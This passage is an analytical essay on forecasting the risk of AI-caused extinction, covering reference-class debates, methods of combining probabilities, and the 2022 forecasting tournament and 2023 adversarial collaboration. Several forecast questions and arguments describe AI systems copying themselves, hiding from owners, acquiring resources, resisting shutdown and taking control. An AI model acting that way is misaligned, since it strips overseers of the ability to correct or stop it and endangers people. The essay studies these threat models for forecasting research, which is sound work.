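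AI fits neither description, because there are no past cases and nobody understands the parts that precisely. Yudkowsky admitted that an inside view of such a process is very uncertain. He still preferred it, because people who disagree about a mechanism can look for evidence about it, whereas people with different "self-evident" reference classes have nothing further to discuss.

He gave Plato two good replies. The first is that if someone has only ever studied human sleep, the human average is a poor estimate for a cat, but it may "still be the best estimate" available. The second is that even if arguing about mechanisms makes it easier to agree, people may agree on something false. The dialogue doesn't refute either reply. An inside view of AI has to predict what happens better than a crude comparison does, not just be easier to argue about.

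Hanson responded that he had never claimed the outside view always wins, only that people neglect it. He also denied that comparisons become useless once the mechanisms differ. He argued that a forecaster needs only an abstraction that covers both cases and helps to predict them, and that social scientists use many of these without knowing the detailed causes. He is right in general, since a demographer can forecast next year's deaths from people's ages without knowing what will kill any of them. But demographers have tested that method on millions of deaths, and Hanson had only four transitions. One reader compared his argument to predicting the next Miss World's shoe size from those of the last four winners.

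Hanson and Yudkowsky continued the argument in a long series of posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Their joint book collects the exchange, and neither had persuaded the other by the end.

### Reference class tennis

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". A user of the forum LessWrong had argued that people should dismiss the singularity because it belongs with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Hanson put it in a class with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, a class in which anyone who predicts more of the same ends up looking absurdly cautious.

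He called this "reference class tennis". Each side answers the other's reference class with a new one, and no rule decides which class is better. Even the outcome wouldn't settle the dispute, because whoever turned out to be right could say afterwards that AI had always been similar to his examples. *Inside/Outside View*, an overview on the same forum, says such a dispute can end only when someone quits the argument, still holding to their own reference class.

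Yudkowsky suspected that people choose reference classes to support what they already believe. In the comments, he and Hanson disagreed about whether aliens would be dangerous. Hanson thought the obvious class was past contact between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology improved, which would suggest very peaceful aliens. Calling either class "the outside view" hides the reasoning behind the choice.

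His own test was whether the new case comes out of the same barrel as the old ones. Suppose a student planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. If she now plans to finish the next one 8 days early, a good forecast is that she will finish it one day early. The new assignment is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other, and the same habits produced them all. Animal brains and steam engines are much less alike than her assignments are, and both are very different from a self-improving AI.

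Hanson said it was unfair to describe him as trying to end the discussion. He proposed comparing the abstractions people rely on, including how ambiguous each one is and how well it has worked before. He wanted Yudkowsky to do this for "intelligence" and "self-improving" too, and Yudkowsky had no objection. Hanson's proposal was the most useful point in the exchange because it applies the same standard to analogies and to arguments about mechanisms.

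### Whether to stop saying "outside view"

By 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought the term "outside view" had become too vague to use. In *Taboo "Outside View"* he listed what people meant by it, relying on his memory of hundreds of conversations. Some were comparing the case with a reference class, as Kahneman had. Others were extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a bias by intuition or deferring to a crowd of experts. Some meant only that a claim sounded too weird. He also made a list for "inside view", and one well-known model of when AI would arrive appeared on both lists.

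Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class. He worried that people would trust the other uses because reference classes have a good reputation. Experiments showing that people finish their assignments about as late as last time don't show that a claim is false because it resembles science fiction. He advised people to drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they were using.

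One reviewer of the post replied that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and that nobody would give up those words. The reviewer thought speakers should just consider whether a more specific phrase would do, and had seen "taboo the outside view" itself make conversations worse. Another reviewer kept the terms because they helped him distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms, without assuming that either is better. Kokotajlo called the moderate version of his proposal sensible but stood by the original.

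A defender of the term "outside view" offered a case in which an outside view of arguments would have helped. Some people had inferred that human-level AI was near from the claim that current systems were as intelligent as insects. Researchers had made much the same comparison in the 1990s about far weaker machines, which was a good reason to ask how anyone had measured an insect's intelligence. The advice also works in Kokotajlo's terms, since saying "people have made this comparison before and were wrong" is more informative than saying "the outside view is sceptical".

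### Many outside views

David Manheim, a superforecaster, objected to the phrase "the outside view" because a question can have several. His example in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) was how long Kim Jong Un would live. A demographer might look up North Korean men of his age, while a doctor might note that his brother died at about 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A political scientist would look at dictators, then narrow the class to dictators of small countries, and then to those with nuclear weapons who knew that Muammar Gaddafi had been killed after giving up his nuclear programme, a class whose only member is Kim. Each specialist chooses a class according to a model of what is most likely to kill him, so every outside view depends on some inside view.

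Manheim advised consulting several reference classes. His readers wanted to know how to weight them, and one offered $100 for a solution. Weighting is difficult because nobody can list all the possible classes, and the ones that come to mind are a biased selection. Equal weights also favour whoever lists the most classes. If a class with a rate of 30% and a class with a rate of 0.01% count equally, the average is 15%. A sceptic could lower it to 6% by splitting the low-rate class into four similar ones, without adding any evidence.

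Manheim doubted that weighting reference classes would solve the problem. He noted that Tesla's share price was then $1,800, although it had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year. The past year's prices were therefore a bad reference class, and other carmakers' shares were no better. It was more useful to treat the price as a random walk, which moves up or down unpredictably from its current level, and to use past data to estimate how large such moves usually are. Nobody has a model for AI that is both this simple and this well tested.

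### Four tests for a reference class

A class should share a causal mechanism with the case being forecast. In 2020, forecasters disagreed over whether Ghislaine Maxwell, then awaiting trial in a New York jail, would live to the end of the year. One started from the 0.3% death rate for American women of her age. Another objected that most of the danger to her didn't come from natural causes, so the death rate didn't reflect it. The same test rules out using humanity's record of surviving asteroids and volcanoes to estimate the risk from AI. It can't choose between the two groups' main classes, though. Very capable AI would resemble *Homo sapiens* among the mammoths in being much more intelligent, and it would resemble earlier machines in that people design it, test it and can try to switch it off. The groups disagree about which resemblance matters more.

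Forecasters should choose a reference class before looking at its rate. Medical researchers do something similar when they register the outcome they will measure before a trial begins, so that they can't later pick whichever one looks best. This rule counts equally against the lists of failed alarms and famous conquistadors, since people remember both because of how they ended. Forecasters can't follow it perfectly, because they already know some outcomes, such as the extinction of the mammoths. They can come closer by writing down which species to include, what period to cover and what counts as a loss, and then asking someone else to do the counting. Even a class chosen without any knowledge of its rate may be irrelevant to AI.

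The class also needs enough cases. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes an early use of reference class forecasting in planning, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The planners had budgeted £320 million. Consultants compared the line with 46 finished rail projects and concluded that the project would need about £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. No class for AI contains 46 comparable cases, and the sceptics' list of failed alarms has only three. A large sample can also mislead if its cases aren't independent. The concerned group's comparison includes 5,831 mammal species, but a single species, ours, spread among all of them, so they count as one case, or perhaps a few dozen if each continent and island counts separately.

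Finally, a class should have helped someone predict a case that wasn't used to build it. Hanson himself recommended something similar in December 2008, which MinibearRex (2012) summarised in *Test Near, Apply Far* as advice to avoid abstractions that deal only with distant things, and to check that the ones we use also work on nearer ones. Both groups have a class that does well on this test. Forecasts of steady growth have repeatedly been more accurate than predictions that some shortage would halt the economy. And anyone who had counted the animals lost in Australia and the Americas could have made a good guess about the fate of New Zealand's moa.

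Neither success carries over safely to AI. A forecaster in 1700 who expected growth to stay as slow as it had been under farming could have cited thousands of years of slow growth, just before the industrial revolution sped it up. Checking a reference class against the past can show that it fails in ordinary times, but it gives little warning of a break in the trend. The moa case is evidence about human hunters, so it may not apply to AI.

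None of the classes passes all four tests. The tests rule out the lists of selected stories and show that the rates from the other classes are less precise than they seem, but the concerned group can still cite a class with a high rate, and the sceptics can still cite classes with low rates.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging log odds

A forecaster who takes both kinds of class seriously has to combine them, and the method she uses matters more than most people expect. Suppose one class gives a 0.01% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and the other gives 30%. She finds the first much more convincing, so she gives it a weight of 90% and the second 10%.

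She could average the probabilities. That gives 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3%.

She could instead average the log odds. The odds are 1 to 9,999 and 3 to 7, and their natural logarithms are about −9.21 and −0.85. The weighted average is 0.9 × (−9.21) + 0.1 × (−0.85), or about −8.37, which converts back to a probability of about 0.02%.

She has used the same classes and the same weights, but the first answer is about 130 times the second. The gap depends on the weights:

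| Weight on the 30% class | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.31% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 15% | 0.65% |
| 90% | 27% | 16% |

The main argument for averaging probabilities is that it follows from the laws of probability if each weight is the probability that its class is the correct guide. If there is a 10% chance that the 30% class is the correct guide and a 90% chance that the other one is, the overall chance of catastrophe is the weighted average. *Probing the Improbable* used this calculation to allow for the chance that an argument is flawed.

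Averaging log odds also gives very low estimates a lot of influence. If the first class gave one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the average of the probabilities would stay at about 3%, but the log-odds answer would fall by a factor of about 63. If the first class gave exactly zero, the log-odds answer would also be zero, however small that class's weight, so a single overconfident sceptic could override everyone else.

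The first argument for using log odds is that averaging probabilities makes very small estimates nearly interchangeable. When she averages probabilities, nearly all of the 3% comes from the class she trusts least. She could replace 0.01%, or one in 10,000, with any smaller figure, even one in a billion, and get practically the same answer.

Averaging log odds also fits well with Bayes' rule. Suppose new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of catastrophe. If she averages log odds, she gets about 0.23% whether she applies the evidence before or after combining the classes. If she averages probabilities instead, she gets 24% when she applies the evidence after combining, but only 8% when she applies it to each class first and then averages with the old weights.

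This inconsistency appears only if someone treats the weights as fixed. If the weights are the chances that each class is the right guide, the evidence should change them too. The evidence was more likely under the class that gave a higher chance of catastrophe, so that class's weight should rise from 10% to about 29%. The average is then 24% in either order.

Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested ways of combining the judgments of more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions from a forecasting tournament. A method that averaged log odds and then pushed the result further from even odds did better than several common alternatives, including a simple average. But those forecasters were all judging the same question, and each had part of the relevant information. Combining two rival reference classes is a different problem, because the forecaster is unsure which of them applies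 at all.

For that reason, averaging probabilities seems the better default here. The result then depends heavily on the weight given to the alarming class, so the forecaster should be able to defend that weight. With these two classes, the 30% class would need a weight of less than 0.4% to reach the 2023 sceptics' median of 0.12%, and about 67% to reach the concerned group's median of 20%. Averaging log odds instead would require weights of about 30% and 94% for the same two forecasts. A sceptic who gives the comparison with other species some weight, but not much, therefore has to specify whether that means 30% or 0.4%.

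### Whether AI extinction has any usable class

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody should trust such calculations. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued with a new preface in 2026), they argue that extinction by AI has no reference class because it is "an event like no other". They place forecasts on a spectrum by how hard it is to find a suitable reference class. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers are counted, but that is accurate enough for the business. Geopolitical events are harder to classify, though a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit from the euro with other failed negotiations or with countries leaving international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor put extinction by AI much further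 along the spectrum, and say that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also consider whether a theory could make up for the missing cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because physics governs how asteroids move, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. In the 2026 preface, they stress that they support forecasting in general and that Narayanan advises a panel of AI forecasters. They criticize the use of these probabilities in public policy.

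The criticism of precise numbers is justified, because reference classes whose estimates differ by a factor of thousands can't support a figure like 7.3%. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the existing comparisons provide no information. Their argument also counts against very low forecasts as much as high ones, since if no class is useful, a sceptic can't justify 0.1% any better than a concerned forecaster can justify 20%.

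Their own examples depend on starting probabilities. They ask whether readers would believe a forecast of an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, and answer "of course not". Readers reject it quickly because they already think an alien landing is very unlikely, and that belief is a starting probability even if they have never written it down.

The same is true of anyone who has to act. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of extinction, and a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 1 in 400,000. A government that accepts those figures but refuses on grounds of cost is acting as though the risk were below that threshold, whether or not it has published a forecast. If it thought the safeguard had only a 1% chance of working, the threshold would rise to 1 in 4,000, and its refusal would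 imply less about the risk.

A forecaster who distrusts single numbers can give a range instead. If she puts the risk somewhere between 0.01% and 30%, the $10 billion safeguard is worth buying at either end of the range, assuming it works, so she doesn't need to be more precise. An equally effective safeguard that cost $10 trillion would be worth buying only if the risk were above 0.25%. Her range extends to both sides of that threshold, so whoever makes the decision will be acting as though the risk were either above or below it.

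## Looking for a test both sides accept: the 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration

People who can't agree on a reference class may still agree on what would change their minds. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's probability for the disputed claim, and the most useful cruxes can be answered long before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute brought the two sides together in a 2022 tournament to see whether they could persuade each other, and in 2023 it asked a smaller group from both sides to look for cruxes.

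### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons or other threats to humanity. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with teammates from their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and scored those predictions. They also offered prizes for persuasive explanations.

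The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also worried more than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and disease, but the gap was widest for AI, and months of discussion hardly narrowed it. The two groups often agreed about the next few years of AI, and neither was clearly more accurate when the first short-range questions resolved.

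Some critics blamed the participants for the lack of movement. Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, said that discussion in the teams had dwindled. If these critics were right, better-prepared people with more time should have moved closer to agreement.

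### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The 2023 project was partly a test of that idea. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and given good reasons. They also recruited 11 concerned participants (AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well) whom they expected to forecast above 10%. The search for the concerned participants began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

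Throughout April and May, the participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on the most important century and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. All of them forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

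| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, but little of the change was due to discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the fact that policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. One of these three halved a forecast of 60% partly for that reason. Only one of the six, the participant who looked into the extinction of other species, cited a better understanding of the historical record.

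The choice of participants made a large disagreement almost certain. In the tournament, the AI experts' odds of extinction were about eight times the superforecasters'. In 2023, when the organisers picked people whose views were further apart, the concerned group's final odds of existential catastrophe were about 200 times the sceptics'. Extinction and existential catastrophe differ slightly, but most of that increase must come from selection. The sceptics had also already been through one long attempt to persuade them, and anyone whose forecast was above 1% afterwards was ineligible for their group. The study is therefore good evidence about whether committed people on each side can persuade each other, but much weaker evidence about how an undecided person would respond to the same arguments.

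The original report, published in March 2024, had a subtitle about the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, which is joint research by people who disagree. A peer-reviewed version by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Its subtitle refers to the method's "limits".

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other. They might have expected different things to happen by 2030, or they might have agreed about 2030 and differed about the decades and centuries after it. Finally, they might have disagreed about something more general than AI, such as how the world changes and which kinds of reasoning to trust.

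### How rare evidence with a ratio of 200 is

A likelihood ratio of about 208 separates the final medians, and people come across stronger evidence than that every day. As Mark Xu pointed out in *Strong Evidence Is Common* (2021), when a stranger tells you his full name, you go from thinking that name very unlikely to being almost sure of it, which takes a likelihood ratio in the millions. Medical tests can also come close to 208. A rapid Covid test detects roughly 70% of infected people who have symptoms and wrongly flags about 0.4% of uninfected people, so a positive result has a ratio of about 175.

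Evidence is this strong only if it would seldom turn up when the claim is false. Few people lie about their names, and few healthy people test positive. Suppose that by 2030 somebody demonstrates an AI that can copy itself and hide from its owners. If that would happen in one in 20 of the futures in which humanity survives, its likelihood ratio can't exceed 20, even if it would happen in every future that ends in catastrophe. For the ratio to reach 208, the demonstration would have to occur in fewer than one in 200 of the safe futures. The same problem applies to arguments, because a clever but mistaken case for catastrophe could be nearly as persuasive as a correct one.

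A forecaster's own probability also limits how often she can expect to see such evidence. Suppose a sceptic whose forecast is 0.12% thinks there is a 10% chance that she will ever reach 20%. Her present forecast should then be at least 2%, because 10% of 20% is 2%. To be consistent with a forecast of 0.12%, she can give herself at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching 20%. So sceptics who doubt that anything will persuade them may just be reasoning consistently from a low forecast.

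The limit is much looser for the concerned group. Someone at 20% gives humanity an 80% chance of survival, and she can consistently assign a probability of up to about 80% that evidence will one day lower her estimate to 0.12%. That could well happen if people live alongside very capable AI for decades without disaster, but it is unlikely in two months of discussion, or even by 2030.

### Whether the groups had understood each other

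At the end of the project, participants wrote down the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. The concerned group correctly reported that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted untested theories. The sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group thought alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) was technically hard and expected commercial pressure to make developers careless. The sceptics also attributed to the concerned group an argument that the group itself made less often, that a disaster on this scale deserves precautions even if it is unlikely.

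Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in one part of their report and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can list an argument accurately without having worked through it, and a few participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, if misunderstanding had been the main cause of the disagreement, people who could state each other's case this well should have changed their forecasts more than they did.

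Research on other disputes also suggests that experts seldom change each other's minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether working with an opponent had led either of them to change their beliefs. About 34% said that it had, 24% said that it hadn't, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, though many better understood when each theory holds. Such collaborations often produce new data, whereas the forecasters in 2023 had only arguments and existing facts to offer each other.

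Facts can change minds even on subjects where people are known to be stubborn. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which an AI responded to the evidence each believer gave, and belief in the conspiracy theory fell substantially and stayed lower. But unlike many claims about past events, a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 can't be checked by looking up the facts.

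People who haven't yet formed a view on AI risk seem easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

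Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. The average attendee treated the evening as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. In the 2023 collaboration, the median concerned participant had moved by about the same factor in the opposite direction over eight weeks.

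This is weak evidence about persuasion and no evidence about AI. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, asked about the change straight after the talk, and relied on people who had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. An equally skilful sceptic might have moved the same newcomers the other way. The paper also reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, based on 29 people who raised their answers and six who lowered them. The ratio compares the hypothesis that people who changed their answers tended to raise them with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to go either way, so it isn't evidence of danger.

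### How to measure what an answer is worth

The participants and organisers of the 2023 project came up with about 250 possible cruxes to look for a difference in expectations about 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider an existential catastrophe if the event happened.

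A question's **value of information** is how much a person should expect the answer to change her forecast. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She will raise her forecast to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts must average 20%, because if she expected the answer to raise her forecast on average, she should have raised it already.

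The measure then puts a number on each change. If p is her old forecast and q is her new one, the change is worth

**q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))**

This is how much better she expects the new forecast to do than the old one under a standard scoring rule. With base-10 logarithms, going from 20% to 28% is worth about 0.0080 and going from 20% to 15.7% is worth about 0.0027. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so the question provides about 2% of that. Because the measure uses logarithms, a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would if the measure used percentage points.

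Among the questions resolving by 2030, the best one for the median concerned participant scored 2.4% of the maximum, and the best one for the median sceptic scored 1.2%. If each participant could instead learn the answer to whichever question mattered most to them, the median gain would be higher, at about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

Six questions had zero value for the median member of each group. One was whether the American economy would average at least 4% annual growth until 2030, and another was whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. People often argue about both as if they mattered a lot to the risk of extinction. The wording may have caused some of the zeros. Both groups cared whether AI systems with different goals would all seek resources and resist shutdown, but the question was only whether four demonstrations of this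 would be published. One concerned participant thought these would not be very hard to produce, and another said the answer would depend on who was judging them.

A second measure, the **value of discrimination**, is how much closer two people should expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer to a question. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and well under 1% if it didn't. They differ only because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and they will then agree almost completely about the risk.

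### The best crux

None of the 2023 questions came close to Alice and Bob's. The best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading models could plan how to replicate on their own, could acquire resources, and could avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The question had a quick version and an hour-long version, and one or the other was the most useful crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

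The median pair on this measure consisted of a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A discovery would push them further apart, because it would alarm Yael much more than Blake. If the evaluators found nothing, the two would move closer together. Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. To combine the two figures, Rosenberg and colleagues took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22%. The expected gap is then

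**0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points**

So the best crux should narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by about one point. The published figure for the remaining gap is slightly lower, at 21.48 points. It appears to come from taking 5.35% off 22.7, but that percentage is the fall in disagreement measured with logarithms, so it doesn't apply directly to a gap in percentage points. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

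Even that single point depends on how Yael's and Blake's estimates of the chance of the discovery are combined. The expected gap stays at 22.7 with Yael's figure of 31.5%, because she can't expect to become less worried on average. It falls to 20.9 with Blake's figure of 15%. All of the expected narrowing therefore comes from giving Blake's figure some weight.

The median sceptic gave the discovery only a 1% chance but would react to it more strongly than Blake, raising their risk estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 10, which is large for a single finding, but the sceptic would still be far below the concerned group. A negative answer would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to about 23%.

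A negative answer might also be less reassuring than it looks. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong complained that one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the rest, because meeting it with models built for specialised hardware would take a team of human engineers. If an AI failed only that criterion, the question could resolve negatively even though the AI had most of the abilities that worried people.

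The forecasts behind these calculations are also fragile. In one question, participants forecast the chance of existential catastrophe if AI killed a large number of people in one event and a larger number in another, both before 2030. The concerned participants' median was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour, which was below their forecast without the two disasters. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Some of the concerned participants also lowered their overall forecasts because of new attention from policymakers, although the group had often said that particular policies would hardly affect its forecasts. Nobody knows how well people can predict their own future opinions, and with 11 people in each group, most of the rankings could easily have been different.

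### Questions that would push the sides apart

Answers to some questions should be expected to widen the gap. The clearest case was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, including Soares, would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimate of the risk. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would lower that estimate to 15% if this happened and raise it to about 34% if it didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at one in a billion, would keep the same estimate either way. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, so it will probably not happen, and the expected gap between them grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

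The same thing happened with a question about a list of AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The median concerned participant thought there was a 65% chance that the policies would be in place by 2030, and found that slightly reassuring. The median sceptic put the chance at 15%. If the policies are not in place by then, as the sceptics expect, the concerned group will become a little more worried, but the sceptics will see no reason to.

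In each case, a crux widens the gap when the sceptics doubt that something reassuring will happen, and narrows it when they doubt that something alarming will. Some disagreements about the near future were large but had little effect on the forecast for 2100. For example, the median concerned participant gave a 65% chance to the four published demonstrations of AI systems seeking resources or resisting shutdown, and the median sceptic gave 14%. Taken one question at a time, different expectations about 2030 therefore explain only a small part of the dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask what people would think if several surprising events happened together, which could have a much larger effect than any single one.

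### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when the question covered more kinds of harm and a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. Dividing the concerned group's odds by the sceptics' odds shows how much evidence separates the medians for each claim:

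| Claim | Sceptics | Concerned | Likelihood ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| Any of the bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

The sceptics expected most of the harm to come later. Their median for the years from 2200 to 3023 was 20%, while the concerned group's was 1%, because the concerned group expected the matter to be decided long before then. Several sceptics said their own forecasts were alarmingly high, and Gus considered even a 1% risk high.

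The two groups agree here, but on a different claim from extinction by 2100. It would be terrible if AI made most people miserable for a while, but the survivors could recover, and 1,000 years leaves plenty of time for things to go wrong. Nobody has a record of forecasting over centuries. The table does show that, contrary to a common view, the sceptics don't think AI is harmless. Someone who wants both groups to support a safeguard would do better to describe it as protection against severe harm from AI than as protection against extinction by 2100.

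Differing views on when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking, and the sceptics' median of 90% was slightly higher than the concerned group's. But the sceptics expected a long delay after that before AI could take control. They thought that some important tasks would still be ones only people could do, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build such an AI but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

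The widest disagreement was about what goals such an AI would have. The concerned group's median chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. The sceptics argued that an AI could have a huge range of goals, few of which would require everyone's death, and that a system trained on human writing would probably pick up human values. Concerned participants replied that almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and no opposition, so people could be an obstacle to goals that have nothing to do with them. Stella added that a model may imitate human behaviour in training without working the way a human mind does, and could then behave very differently in a new situation.

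The sceptics point to the number of harmless goals an AI could have, but that number matters only if training is about as likely to produce any given harmless goal as any given dangerous one. The concerned group's argument shows why an AI with an unlimited goal might be dangerous, but doesn't show that developers will build one or fail to stop it. Experiments could help establish what goals training tends to produce, which may be why alignment research featured in so many of the concerned group's best cruxes.

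### Different views of how the world works

Rosenberg and colleagues came to think that much of the dispute had little to do with AI. They saw this in how the two groups read the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The groups read it in opposite ways because one assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the other looked at what happened to other large mammals once humans arrived.

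These starting points also affect how each side interprets new evidence, even when neither ignores any facts. Suppose AI improves quickly for another five years and does no great harm. A sceptic can see this as the usual pattern, in which people find and fix the faults in a new technology. A concerned forecaster can say that the AI was not yet capable enough to be dangerous, so five safe years were to be expected whether or not more capable AI would be dangerous.

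The sceptics also generally distrusted detailed stories about the future. Blake told Wesley, a concerned participant, that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. Blake thought the concerned group imagined bad futures much more easily than good ones and paid too little attention to how governments and the public would react. Wesley answered that the future could go many ways and that very few of them leave humans alive. The two were sorting the possible futures differently, as people do with the balls in Laplace's urns. The number of kinds of good or bad future a person can think of is weak evidence of how probable either is.

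Their biggest disagreement about evidence was how far to trust an argument with several untested steps. Gus had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to be very sceptical of them. Wesley thought the central argument was simple: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

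The crux forecasts give some support to the idea that this difference is sincere. One question asked participants to suppose that, by 2030, there was a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had studied it carefully expected to work. The median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. The sceptic's forecast could have gone lower, since it would fall to 0.05% if investment in AI collapsed. So the sceptics gave little weight to theory even when it was good news, which is hard to explain if they were looking for reasons not to worry. It may also matter that experts chosen by the concerned group would have decided whether the solution counted.

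History has examples for both sides. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day or so Leo Szilard had worked out how a chain reaction might do it, although nobody yet knew of an element that would sustain one. He was right, and the first reactor ran in 1942. Szilard's theory made a definite prediction, and physicists checked the crucial step within a few months of the discovery of fission in December 1938. Ehrlich's argument about famine also seemed to follow from known facts, but it failed because farming improved faster than he assumed. A theory with several steps deserves more trust when the steps can be tested separately. That favours the sceptics' demand for demonstrations, as long as the demonstrations can come before the disaster.

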